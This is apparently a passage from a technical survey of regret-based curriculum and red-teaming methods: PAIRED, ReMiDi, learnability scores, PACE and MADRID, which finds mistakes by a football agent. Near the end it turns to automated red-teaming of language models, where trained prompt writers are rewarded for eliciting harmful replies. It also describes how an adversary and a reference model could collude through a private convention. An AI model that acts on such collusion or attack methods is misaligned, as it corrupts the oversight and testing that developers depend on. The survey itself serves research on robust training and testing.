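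Ordinary PAIRED failed to learn in the 2021 experiments. Gur and colleagues attribute this partly to the two agents scoring very similarly, especially early in training, which left the estimated regret close to zero. Their example is a shopping site whose home page has many elements but only one button leading to the account page. Both agents mostly collect penalties for wrong actions, so their scores stay within a narrow range. The adversary therefore gets almost as little reward for this page, which can be completed, as it would for an impossible one.

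The first of two changes, Flexible PAIRED, is the two-agent variant from the table. It did considerably better than ordinary PAIRED on web pages, although the same formula had done worse in the mazes. A plausible reason is that keeping the same agent as the reference helps while that agent is improving but hinders training once it stops.

The flexible estimate is still zero when both agents fail equally badly, so the second change was a difficulty budget. The adversary has a "skip" action that adds nothing to the page. An extra term in the adversary's training makes skipping more likely when the better agent's score is negative, which leads to smaller pages, and less likely when the score is positive. The budget improved both ordinary PAIRED and the flexible version. With both changes, agents completed more than 80% of tasks at the easiest of four difficulty levels, on sites not used in training.

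The 2022 follow-up turned the budget into an explicit reward. In the basic version, the adversary gains N/N_max for a page with N components if the best agent scores above a threshold, and loses the same amount if the best agent scores below a second threshold. If N_max is 50, the adversary loses 0.8 for a 40-component page that no agent completes, but only 0.2 for a 10-component one. This gives it a reason to simplify its pages even when regret is zero on all of them. Gur and colleagues combined this reward with a regret estimate that compares the best agent's average score with the average of all agents, and tested the method against PAIRED, using two agents for each.

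| Test site | PAIRED | Regret estimate plus difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Login | 20% | 92% |
| Address | 8% | 98% |
| Payment | 16% | 93% |
| Flight booking | 20% | 95% |
| Shopping | 6% | 95% |

These success rates are averages over five training runs. In grid tasks that involved finding keys and opening doors, where agents often earned no reward, the new method solved 45% of tasks and PAIRED solved 16%.

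Much of the improvement came from the difficulty reward, which made up 80% or 90% of the weight in the variations the 2022 paper reports. That reward was enough on its own for easier sites such as the payment form, but combining it with regret worked better on more complicated sites. The difficulty reward also needed careful tuning. One version completed 87% of flight bookings with both thresholds at −0.2 and 10% with both at 0.2. The method depends on component counts being a good measure of difficulty. Early tests also suggested that it does not suit tasks whose goal cannot be reached, so it cannot replace a validity check where such tasks exist.

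A perfect reference agent might not have helped. Gur and colleagues consider a chain of steps that is always possible to complete and earns the same reward however long it takes. An agent that chooses correctly half the time gets through ten steps without a mistake about once in 1,000 attempts, and through twenty about once in a million. With a perfect reference agent, regret is exact and is highest where the agent being trained is least likely to succeed, so the adversary would keep making the chain longer. A weak reference agent would instead give the adversary no guidance on long chains. The web tasks were less extreme because they included a small penalty for each step, which lowers the best possible score on longer tasks.

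### When the target falls behind

A capable reference agent can cause a different problem if the target does not keep up. Mediratta and colleagues observed this in 2023 in a car-racing simulation, where the adversary drew closed tracks by placing 12 points. Early in training, these tracks led the reference agent to outperform the target, which never caught up. After about 2 million training steps the tracks became much simpler, and the reference agent kept scoring well on them. After 5 million steps the target still could not drive simple round tracks, although the reference agent had learned to do so with the same algorithm and training tracks.

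The regret signal worked as intended here, since the tracks were drivable and the target did worse than it could have. The adversary kept earning a high reward for easy tracks because the target did not learn from them, even though the easiest track the target fails is, in theory, a good one to train on.

The study tested two main remedies. One was the entropy bonus described earlier. The other was to have the target copy the reference agent, using an extra training term that penalises differences between their action probabilities. In some runs the reference agent also copied the target. The table adds the copying runs and the racing scores to the earlier maze results.

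| Training method | Car racing, mean score on 20 tracks | Mazes with 25 walls, solve rate | Mazes with up to 60 walls, solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Target copies reference agent | 129 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Both agents copy each other | 220 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Entropy bonus, target copies | 386 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Entropy bonus, both copy | 641 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
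| Comparison method without a trained adversary | 531 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The comparison method in the racing and 25-wall columns is Jiang and colleagues' regret filter on random levels. For mazes with up to 60 walls, it is a later method that also randomly changes saved mazes.

The entropy bonus helped in all three settings. Copying helped most in racing, where the target had fallen furthest behind, but in the 25-wall mazes it hurt performance unless combined with the bonus. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the reference agent did not need to copy the target in those mazes because the two already scored about equally. No single combination was best in every setting. The results may also somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers chose training settings partly by performance on three of the 20 test tracks and three of the 12 test mazes.

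These repairs made trained adversaries competitive in 2023. Mead and colleagues still described methods that replay saved levels as generally better in 2026, although they consider a trained adversary necessary as environments grow larger.

### What this suggests for language models

None of these experiments used language models, so applying their results to language models is an inference. A second copy of the target would be a convenient reference agent, but the two copies share most of their weaknesses. Where both always fail, the estimated regret is zero even if a different model would pass easily, so an adversary rewarded for estimated regret would have no incentive to find these shared failures.

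Two identical copies can produce positive regret estimates by chance. If each passes a task with probability p, and we subtract the target's average from the reference agent's best result in four attempts, the expected estimate is 1 − (1 − p)^4 − p. This is about 0.44 at p = 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1, so the adversary would in effect look for tasks with an intermediate solve rate. Developers can reward an intermediate solve rate directly, without a second model. *CompassPlay* (2026), which studies language models that set tasks for other models or for themselves, describes a common reward of 1 minus the solve rate for tasks that the target passes sometimes but not always.

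A stronger model would make a better reference agent, but tasks beyond its ability would still look impossible.

Collusion would be easiest in a conversation. An adversary that reads each reply before writing its next message is in much the same position as the one that changed the robot's joints during an attempt. If it could recognise the reference agent by its style, it could ask that model easy follow-up questions and ask the target hard ones. The equivalent of the hopper safeguard would be to write every message in advance and send the same ones to both models, but the test would then miss attacks that depend on adapting to the target's replies.

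Identical messages would not prevent every form of collusion. If the adversary and the reference agent train together, they could develop a private convention, such as always treating 37 as the correct answer to "pick a number from 1 to 100". The reference agent would then score 1, and a target guessing at random would average 0.01. Freezing the reference agent would stop it from learning such a convention, but the adversary could still search for questions that the frozen model happens to answer in the required way.

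## Ambiguous and random tasks: cases that regret prefers although nothing can be learned from them

A strong reference agent facing the same cases as the target would avoid the problems seen with robot joints and web pages. But even exact regret can be highest on cases where the target has nothing left to learn.

### Two mazes that look the same

Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with a T-maze, a corridor that ends at a junction with the goal on the left or on the right. The agent cannot see the goal, so the two versions look identical to it. It scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for turning the wrong way. No single policy is perfect on both versions, although each version has a perfect policy. An agent that always turns left has a regret of 0 when the goal is on the left and 2 when it is on the right. An agent that picks a side at random scores 0 on average, so its regret is 1 on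 both versions, which is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve.

Irreducible regret is the regret that remains when the target does as well as its information allows. According to *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026), it is zero exactly when some action is optimal in every hidden situation that the target's observations leave possible. For example, two mazes may differ behind a wall, but the target can still reach zero regret if both require a left turn.

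Suppose the adversary can also build ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal scores 0.9 and failing scores 0. Regret on these is at most 0.9, while at least one of the T-mazes always has a regret of 1 or more. At equilibrium the adversary builds each T-maze half the time and never builds an ordinary maze. The target may then never learn to solve ordinary mazes, yet it counts as a minimax regret policy, because its largest regret is 1 and no policy can do better. Theorem 1 does not apply here, since it holds only when one policy can succeed on every solvable case. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

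The first demonstration used a game with six cases and two possible actions. When every case looked different, training on regret found the best action for all six. In a second version, the cases looked alike in pairs, and the two cases in each pair had opposite correct actions. In one pair, the correct action scored 1 and the wrong one −1, so the irreducible regret was 1. In another pair, the scores were ±0.1 in one case and ±0.7 in the other. Choosing at random there gives regrets of 0.1 and 0.7, while choosing the second case's correct action 87.5% of the time would bring both to 0.175. Since even 0.7 is less than 1, an adversary that maximizes regret prefers the ±1 pair. In the experiment, it soon chose only that pair, and the target never reached the best achievable regret on the other pairs.

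### ReMiDi: moving on from cases that cannot improve

The remedy that Beukman and colleagues propose is ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), which trains in rounds:

1. Train the target against a regret-maximising adversary until neither can improve, and save the cases the adversary uses.
2. Fix the target's behaviour for every history that can occur in the saved cases. A history is everything the target has seen and done so far in an attempt.
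3. Start a new adversary that can choose only from the remaining cases, and reward it for regret. The target may change its behaviour only where its history shows that it is not in a saved case.
4. Save the new adversary's cases too, and repeat until no cases remain.

Because the T-mazes are excluded after the first round, the next adversary has to build ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that the largest regret over all cases stays at its minimum throughout. Each round also lowers the largest regret among the remaining cases or leaves it unchanged.

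The working version takes several shortcuts. It selects from random cases instead of training an adversary, and it starts a new round after a fixed number of updates because equilibrium is hard to detect. It also trains a single network on the parts of attempts that differ from saved cases, so it preserves earlier behaviour only approximately.

In the maze experiment, a method that selected cases by exact regret trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi moved on to other mazes after the first round and did better. In another experiment, half of the random mazes blindfolded the agent by replacing its view with zeros. Selection by regret chose almost only these mazes. The resulting agent still solved many test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's agent did.

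A game with 64 levers, only one of them correct, is an extreme example. The agent scores 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other when it can see the answer, and 10 or −10 when the answer is hidden. Random guessing on a hidden answer averages about −9.7, a regret of about 19.7, while regret on a visible answer can never exceed 2. The agent whose cases were selected by regret therefore trained almost entirely on hidden answers, and it failed even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's agent always pulled the correct lever when it was visible. Both agents were right about one time in 64 when it was hidden.

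The last experiment used four simulated robots. In some cases, the robot had to walk while the adversary distorted its movements. In others, it had to guess which of two actions was correct, for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table shows the average scores for walking without distortion after ten training runs.

| Robot | Selection by regret | Selection by success reward | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
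| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Both regret and the success reward led to training mainly on the guessing cases, so regret had no advantage here.

Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to have high irreducible regret, and they note that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some, one policy can do well on every case. In others, imperfect regret estimates happen to hide the problem, so more accurate estimates could make it worse. ReMiDi also requires knowing which histories each saved case can produce. They could compute this exactly in these experiments, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere. ReMiDi also doesn't reject ambiguous cases, so it trains on them for at least one round.

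### Two repositories with the same visible text

The same problem can arise in code. Suppose two repositories contain identical code and the same bug report, which says that a function for calculating averages crashes on an empty list. The hidden tests in repository A require the repaired function to return `None`, and those in repository B require it to return 0. Each repository has a repair that passes, but the target has no information showing which repair a given repository needs.

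If the target returns `None` with probability q and 0 otherwise, its regret is 1 − q on repository A and q on repository B. Suppose the adversary can also choose an ordinary bug that the target repairs 70% of the time and could learn to repair every time.

| Target's answer | Regret on A | Regret on B | Regret on the ordinary bug | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always `None` | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | B |
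| `None` 80% of the time | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | B |
| `None` half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | A or B |

The target's best strategy is to give each answer half the time, which leaves a regret of 0.5 on each repository. The adversary therefore never chooses the ordinary bug. If the target repaired that bug only 10% of the time, its regret would be 0.9, and the adversary would choose it until the target repaired it half the time. A single ambiguous pair can stop the target from improving on any other bug once it solves that bug about 50% of the time.

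The success reward would lead to the same choices, since a perfect score is possible on all three tasks. Adding a sentence to the bug report that states what the function should return for an empty list would solve the problem under either reward.

ReMiDi would train first on the two repositories and then on the ordinary bug. But an adversary that writes text could rename a variable or reword the report, and an exact comparison would treat the result as a new case. ReMiDi would need a way to recognise when two different texts pose the same unanswerable question.

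### Tests that pass by chance

An ambiguous task has a correct answer that the target cannot know, but some tests have no correct answer because the result depends on chance. For example, a test that depends on network timing might pass with probability p whatever the code does. Every policy then has an expected score of p, so exact regret is zero.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless lists randomness as a cause of irreducible regret. In its example, the score cannot rise above 0.7, so regret is at least 0.3. As in the earlier coin-flip example, this is true only if the comparison policy can score 1 by knowing how each random event will turn out.

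The way a case is defined can determine whether regret compares a policy with the best one chosen before or after the random draw. For random environments, Beukman and colleagues suggest treating the random seed, a number that determines every random draw, as part of the case. For a coin-flip guess, the best policy is then in effect chosen after the coin lands, so the regret is 0.5 instead of 0. A test that ignores the code still has zero regret, since under any given seed all policies get the same result.

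Estimated regret can be large even when exact regret is zero. On a random test, the target and the reference agent perform like two identical copies of one model, so the earlier formula for the reference agent's best attempt minus the target's average applies. With eight attempts each, the expected estimate is

1 − (1 − p)^8 − p.

The table compares this with subtracting one average from the other.

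| Chance that the test passes | Exact regret | Best of eight minus average | Average minus average | Standard deviation of the difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.26 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a test that passes at random, the best-of-eight regret estimate peaks at about 0.65, when the test passes about 26% of the time. That is higher than the adversary's reward of 0.6 for a learnable bug that the reference agent always repairs and the target repairs 40% of the time. Training the target will eventually reduce the reward for the learnable bug, but it will never reduce the reward for the random test.

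More attempts make this worse. With 64 attempts, the peak rises to about 0.92, at a pass rate of about 6%. As the number of attempts grows, the estimate for any test that can pass at all approaches 1 − p, which is the success reward. Using the reference agent's best attempt therefore still excludes impossible cases but loses regret's protection against random ones.

Subtracting averages removes this bias but leaves noise. If both agents pass a test half the time, the reference agent's average over eight attempts will exceed the target's by at least 0.25 in about 23% of comparisons, and by at least 0.5 in about 4%. An adversary trained on many such comparisons can learn that these tests give no reward on average. But a program that scores 1,000 such tests once each and keeps the highest-scoring ones would select tests that scored well by chance, since about 38 would have an estimated regret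 of 0.5 or more. Scoring the selected tests again with new attempts would identify most of these false positives.

Setting negative estimates to zero, as Dennis and colleagues did in their best maze runs, brings back some of the bias. Positive differences that arise by chance are no longer cancelled out by negative ones, so a test that passes half the time would earn the adversary about 0.10 on average.

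Developers can also check for randomness directly by running a test several times on the same code and rejecting the test if the results differ. If a test passes half the time, eight runs have a more than 99% chance of producing different results. But a test that passes 95% of the time would still give the same result in all eight runs about 66% of the time, so this check mainly removes the most erratic tests.

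### Scores that need no reference agent

The regret filter of Jiang and colleagues needs no reference agent and can use either of two regret estimates. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), described earlier, is the target's highest score so far on a level minus its predicted score. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which results exceed the prediction, counting worse-than-expected results as zero.

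Both scores are low for impossible levels, but neither excludes random ones. Suppose a test passes with probability p and the target correctly predicts a score of p. After the first pass, MaxMC stays at 1 − p. For a test that passes 5% of the time, that is 0.95, and the target has a 99% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. Positive value loss is 1 − p when the test passes and zero when it fails, so it averages p(1 − p). To favour harder levels, Mead and colleagues later proposed a score based on worse-than-expected results. In this one-step example, it also averages p(1 − p), up to a constant factor, because the result falls p below the prediction whenever the test fails. Their derivation assumes a deterministic environment.

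In the robot-navigation tests described earlier, MaxMC rose slightly with the solve rate, though it would have fallen if the target's predictions had been accurate. Positive value loss was only weakly related to how much the target could learn. Rutherford and colleagues attribute both results to poor predictions by a target that sees little of its surroundings. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites their finding that such scores become noisy when rewards are rare.

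### Choosing cases the target sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues replaced these estimates with a learnability score, p(1 − p), where p is now the target's measured solve rate. They reasoned that p is the chance that the target succeeds and can learn from the attempt, and 1 − p is its room for improvement. The score is zero if the target always fails or always succeeds, and highest at 0.25 if it succeeds half the time. Their method typically tests the target on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and trains it on a mixture of these and new random levels.

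They evaluated each trained agent on the levels where it did worst, out of 10,000 random levels known to be solvable. Learnability produced more robust agents than the regret estimates in single-robot navigation and standard mazes. In single-robot navigation, the only alternative that matched learnability scored each level by 1 − p and considered only solvable levels, which is essentially the success reward with a validity check. Without the check, the same score performed poorly because it selected unsolvable levels.

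Other researchers have quickly adopted learnability. Monette and colleagues extended it to tasks with more than two possible scores, using the variance of the target's scores. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses p(1 − p) to select game levels, and *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) applies it to training questions for language models.

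A random test that the target passes half the time has the highest possible learnability, and training never lowers it. Rutherford and colleagues therefore restrict their method to deterministic tasks, as do Monette and colleagues in their extension of it. Variance in the results can come from the target's inconsistent behaviour or from the test itself, and both affect the score in the same way.

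A scorer that makes random mistakes causes the same confusion. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses language-model training with such scorers and finds that learning slows as the chance of rejecting a correct answer plus the chance of accepting a wrong one rises towards 1. The table applies this to a target that answers a question correctly 90% of the time, with both error rates equal.

| Error rate | Observed solve rate | Learnability score | 1 minus the two error rates |
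|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

As the scorer gets worse, the learnability score rises while the target learns less. At an error rate of 0.5, the question gets the highest possible score, but the target learns nothing from it. Selecting by learnability could therefore fill a training set with questions whose scorers are broken. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends reporting how many proposed tasks fail validity checks, alongside solve rates and measures of variety.

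Ambiguous cases cause less trouble. In the example with two repositories, both have a learnability of 0.25 when the target gives each answer half the time. If the target starts always choosing `None`, its solve rate falls to 0 on repository B and rises to 1 on the other. Both learnability scores then drop to zero, and training moves on to other tasks. A regret-maximising adversary would keep choosing repository B, where the regret is now 1.

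The same property can hide a failure that training could fix. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to run to the corner instead of looking for the cheese. It would then always fail in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so learnability would be zero but exact regret high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to minimax regret avoids this error, although the guarantee weakens by the amount of irreducible regret when the target cannot see everything. In their experiments, training on estimated regret reduced the error but did not always prevent it.

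Learnability also did poorly when Mead and colleagues added keys and locked doors to their mazes. They suggest that the final result of an attempt may provide too little information when few random mazes require the key.

### Measuring how much the target changes

A newer approach scores a case by how much training on it changes the target. In *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the target attempts a random level and the program makes a trial update to the target's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. If θ_old and θ_new are the parameters before and after the update and α is the step size, the score is

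(1/α) × ‖θ_new − θ_old‖².

The program then undoes the update and saves the level if its score is high enough. The formula comes from a linear approximation. If the update follows the slope of the target's expected score on the level, the improvement is roughly the slope times the distance moved, which equals the formula. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real training does not follow this idealised derivation exactly.

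On twelve test mazes, PACE had a solve rate of 96.4%, averaged over the middle half of the results, compared with 80.8% for the best competing method. In Craftax, a more complex survival game, it scored 0.694 compared with 0.618 by the same average, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Neither result measures how many impossible or random levels PACE selected.

An impossible level should get a score near zero once the target expects to fail, because failing then gives it no reason to change. Random levels are harder to exclude. Suppose a target guesses heads or tails with equal probability, using a single parameter, and expects a score of 0.5. If heads is always correct, a simple update moves the parameter towards heads by 0.25α after every attempt, whichever guess the target made. If a fair coin decides the correct answer, the update is the same size but its direction is random,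 so the changes cancel out over time. Squaring removes the direction, so PACE gives both tasks the same score of 0.0625α, although the target can learn only from the first.

Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, tested a similar score on images with deliberately random labels. A program chose which of four groups of images to train a classifier on, and between 0% and 75% of the labels in each group were random. Choosing by prediction error favoured the noisiest group, and noise also degraded a score based on the squared size of the update. Their own score compares each update with a running average of earlier ones, in which random changes largely cancel out. Using this score, the program divided training almost equally among the groups, so it neither favoured nor avoided the noisy ones. They computed the score on a model that makes predictions, so it would need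 adapting before it could select cases for a target that acts.

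## Testing a finished football agent with regret: MADRID

The methods described so far choose cases for a target that is still learning. Red-teaming usually starts after training, when developers want to know where the finished system fails. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) uses regret for that purpose. Its method, MADRID, searches for football positions that a fixed agent plays badly and another agent plays better.

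MADRID tests TiZero, which controls the ten outfield players of a team in Google Research Football, a simulated eleven-a-side game. Lin, Huang and colleagues trained it for 45 days, mostly against earlier versions of itself (*TiZero*, 2023). It won 85.0% of its evaluation matches and lost 6.5%. Each match lasts 3,000 steps, so TiZero could handle many situations poorly and still win most matches.

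### How the search works

MADRID builds on MAP-Elites, a search method that sorts candidate solutions into the cells of a grid and keeps the best one found for each cell. In MADRID, each candidate is a starting position, given as coordinates for the ball and the 20 outfield players. The ball's location determines which of 160 areas of the pitch the position belongs to. Each area has a separate cell for each of 51 reference agents, so the grid, called the archive, can hold 160 × 51 = 8,160 positions. The reference agents are 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and the game's built-in easy, medium and hard bots.

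The archive starts with random positions. The search then repeats five steps:

1. Pick a stored position and the reference agent it belongs to.
2. Move the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. Let the reference agent play the new position against TiZero, and let TiZero play the same side against a copy of itself. An attempt ends at the first goal or after 128 steps, and scores 1 for a goal scored, 0 for no goal and −1 for a goal conceded.
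4. Subtract TiZero's result from the reference agent's, and average the difference over four repeats.
5. Store the new position in the cell that matches its ball location and reference agent, if that cell is empty or holds a position with lower estimated regret.

If V(A, B) is the expected result of team A against team B from a given position, the search is looking for high values of

estimated regret = V(reference agent, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

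Regret can range from −2 to 2. The grid stops the search from returning thousands of versions of one mistake. Samvelyan later used a similar grid for language-model prompts in a method called Rainbow Teaming.

### Why failure alone would be a poor score

The same search could instead reward every goal that TiZero concedes. The table compares the two rewards on five invented positions. The success reward is the negative of TiZero's result.

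| Starting position | Reference agent's result | TiZero's result | Success reward | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent has an unstoppable shot | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| TiZero lets in a goal that good defending prevents | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| TiZero wastes a clear chance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| TiZero scores an own goal from an attacking position | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| TiZero takes a difficult chance | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

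The success reward is the same for the hopeless position and the two avoidable goals, and it is zero for the wasted chance. Hopeless positions are also easy to produce when a program can place the ball and the players almost anywhere. Since TiZero plays both sides, a conceded goal may just mean that the other team attacked well from a good position.

Samvelyan and colleagues did not run a search based on failure alone, but researchers in other fields have found that such searches can turn up failures that may have been unavoidable. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), a work on aircraft collision avoidance, describes a search for near-collisions that found 25 in 100 simulated three-aircraft encounters. In one of them, an aircraft was caught between a second one below and a third descending from above, and it was unclear whether any instruction to the pilots could have resolved the conflict.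 In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) criticize earlier tests of programs that manage network traffic because searches for low reward often turned up outages that no program could have handled.

### Reference agents in place of the best policy

No reference agent can have a higher expected result than the best possible policy, so an expected gap of 0.5 means TiZero's exact regret is at least 0.5.

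MADRID needs only a position where a reference agent does better than TiZero, so the reference agent can be weaker overall. TiZero was stronger than the reference agents, and the average gap on random positions was therefore slightly below zero. *Adaptive Stress Testing* gives another example of a weaker system exposing faults in a stronger one. The search looked for near-collisions that happened with a new avoidance system, ACAS X, but not with its predecessor, TCAS. ACAS X had reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54% on large sets of simulated encounters. Even so, 28 of the 27,000 flight paths that the search returned contained a near-collision under ACAS X, and TCAS avoided the near-collision in the examples that the paper describes.

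If every reference agent were weaker than TiZero on every position, no expected gap would be positive. The archive would still fill up, because an empty cell accepts any position, but its gaps would be near or below zero, apart from a few that were positive by chance. A developer could not conclude from such an archive that TiZero plays well, because a mistake that every agent makes looks the same as a position that cannot be saved.

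Using 48 saved versions of the target has a limitation, since they could all share a mistake that TiZero made throughout its training. The built-in bots follow different rules and may not share it. However, Lin and colleagues note that the hard bot controls the game engine directly, so a bot's better result may depend on control that TiZero lacks. The saved versions' successes are more convincing because they use the same observations and actions as TiZero.

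MADRID evaluates each new position with one reference agent. Hè and colleagues' tool, REGUARD, runs several references on every test case and subtracts the target's score from the best reference score. When it tests Sage, a trained program that decides how fast a computer sends data, it uses three conventional algorithms as references. Using the best of several references gives a tighter lower bound on regret but requires more simulation.

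Hè and colleagues also prove how close the search comes to the worst case. Let ε be the shortfall between the estimated regret of the case it returns and the highest estimated regret of any allowed case. Let δ be the amount by which the best reference falls short of the best possible score on the case where exact regret is highest. Then

exact regret of the returned case ≥ highest exact regret − ε − δ.

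The exact regret of the returned case is at least its estimated regret, which is within ε of the highest estimate. The highest estimate is at least the estimate for the true worst case, and that estimate is at most δ below the true worst case's exact regret. The formula shows how the errors ε and δ limit the search, but calculating them would require knowing the optimum, which the search can only approximate.

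### What MADRID found

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches, using three random seeds. The first generated random positions and kept no archive. The second kept an archive but filled it with new random positions instead of altering stored ones. It did almost as well as MADRID at first, then fell behind. All three used the same regret score, so the experiment compares search methods and doesn't test the choice of regret over failure.

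After 5,000 iterations (about eight and a half days), a nominally weaker reference agent outperformed TiZero in around 90% of the positions MADRID found. The reference agents scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of their other attempts ended without a goal. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, attributes those goalless attempts to randomness in the game. High-regret positions appeared all over the pitch, but the highest-regret ones tended to be near the goal that the reference agent was attacking. As reference agents, later versions of TiZero exposed larger gaps than earlier ones, and the bots did about as well as versions from the middle of training.

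The researchers then watched the positions with the highest regret and described eleven kinds of mistake. In one, TiZero passed to a teammate who was clearly offside and gave away a free kick, while the reference agent ran straight at the goal and scored. In another, TiZero shot into its own goal from a position where the reference agent often counterattacked successfully. TiZero also took shots from narrow angles when moving slightly towards the centre would have given it a better chance.

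High regret can come from a fault in either team. TiZero's players always sprint, and its defenders try to block opponents instead of tackling them. A reference agent moved slowly with the ball past three of these defenders and scored. TiZero did not exploit this weakness when it attacked its own copy, so the position had high regret, but the more obvious fault was in the defending team. The reference agent might have had no advantage against defenders who tackle.

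### Were the positions winnable?

Samvelyan and colleagues report no separate check that the positions were winnable. They rely on the reference agent's better result in each position. If a reference agent reliably scores where TiZero does not, the position was winnable against TiZero. But an estimated regret of 1 can also mean that TiZero conceded and the reference agent just prevented a goal. In that case, the result shows only that TiZero could have avoided losing.

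The certificate also doesn't show that the position could arise in a real match, because MADRID can place players in ways that normal play might never produce. Hè and colleagues supplement regret with a validity check, letting the operator restrict the search to realistic network conditions, for example by capping the share of lost data.

The main doubt is whether the gaps are repeatable, because the same shot from the same position may score or miss. Suppose TiZero and a reference agent are equally good at a position, each scoring in half its attempts and never conceding. Over four attempts each, the reference agent will appear better by at least 0.75 goals per attempt about 3.5% of the time. If the search tries 30 such positions for one cell, there is a 66% chance that at least one shows a gap that large. Keeping the highest estimate therefore tends to select lucky results, as with the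 random tests discussed earlier.

MAP-Elites has a known weakness in that lucky candidates can displace better ones. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) explains this problem and describes the most common remedy as averaging scores over a fixed number of repeated evaluations, as MADRID does. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023), candidates that MAP-Elites had kept after a single evaluation proved weaker when evaluated again. Retesting stored candidates during the search worked better in that study than requiring reliable results before storing them.

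Samvelyan and colleagues do not report retesting the final archive with new attempts. With twenty new attempts each, the equally good agents in the example above would differ by 0.5 or more in the reference agent's favour only about 0.1% of the time, compared with 14% for four attempts. Another useful control would be to run the whole search with an exact copy of TiZero as the reference agent. Every expected gap would then be zero, so any regret in that archive would be due to luck alone.

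Even so, many of the gaps are probably real. The baseline with an archive also kept its luckiest results, yet MADRID overtook it by altering stored positions. If those positions had been high-regret only by chance, altering them should have worked no better than choosing new ones at random. Some of the advantage could come from finding positions with more variable outcomes, but that would not easily explain the recurring mistakes in the videos.

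The highest reported estimate, 1.75, is also unlikely to be pure luck. Over four repeats, it requires the two agents' total scores to differ by 7 out of a possible 8. Either the reference agent scored every time and TiZero conceded three times, or the reference agent scored three times and TiZero conceded every time, with the remaining attempt goalless. Two equally good agents would produce this result at most 0.3% of the time in a single test of one position, although a search that tests thousands of positions has many opportunities to produce it by chance.

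### What changes when the target is fixed

Testing a finished agent doesn't require an equilibrium because the test, unlike PAIRED's theorems, offers no guarantee about a trained policy. Samvelyan's thesis includes both kinds of work. Its guarantee for MAESTRO, which trains agents on high-regret combinations of environment and opponent, applies only at equilibrium. MADRID's evidence comes from individual positions, and a repeatable positive gap remains valid even if the search stops early or misses worse positions elsewhere.

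Because both agents are fixed, the private conventions and stalled training described earlier cannot arise. MADRID also sets the starting position, so both agents begin from the same one.

REGUARD shows that an adversary can react to the target and still keep the comparison fair. Its adversary observes the target's state when choosing the next network condition, then applies the same condition to every reference at the same step. Unlike the robot adversary described earlier, it cannot push one agent harder than the other. The comparison in *Adaptive Stress Testing* is less strict. Both simulations receive the same random seeds, but once the aircraft behave differently, the same seed can lead to different pilot manoeuvres. The older system may therefore have avoided some collisions partly because it faced an easier encounter.

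Hè and colleagues also repaired the failures they found, a step Samvelyan and colleagues left for future work. They compared each network program's decisions with those of the successful reference and wrote simple rules to correct the program in risky situations. In the first round, the rules removed 79% to 85% of the performance gap without retraining, which is strong evidence that most of the lost performance was recoverable. The repaired program was a new target, so they ran the search again. After three rounds, the average gap the search found for Sage had fallen from 63.8% to 3.8%.

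## Red-team prompt writers rewarded for success, and what a regret term would change

MADRID needs reference agents because some football positions are lost whatever a team does. Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan's similar search for language-model prompts, doesn't use them in its main version, and neither do most other programs that write red-team prompts. These programs use the success reward, with a judge deciding whether the target's reply is harmful. The success reward is easier to justify for prompts than for football, because a language model can avoid failing by refusing a harmful request.

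### The standard objective

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one language model to write prompts that make another misbehave. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the aim as finding as many prompts as possible whose replies get a high harm score. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, write the usual objective as

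maximise E[H(x, y)] − β × KL(adversary ‖ ordinary language model).

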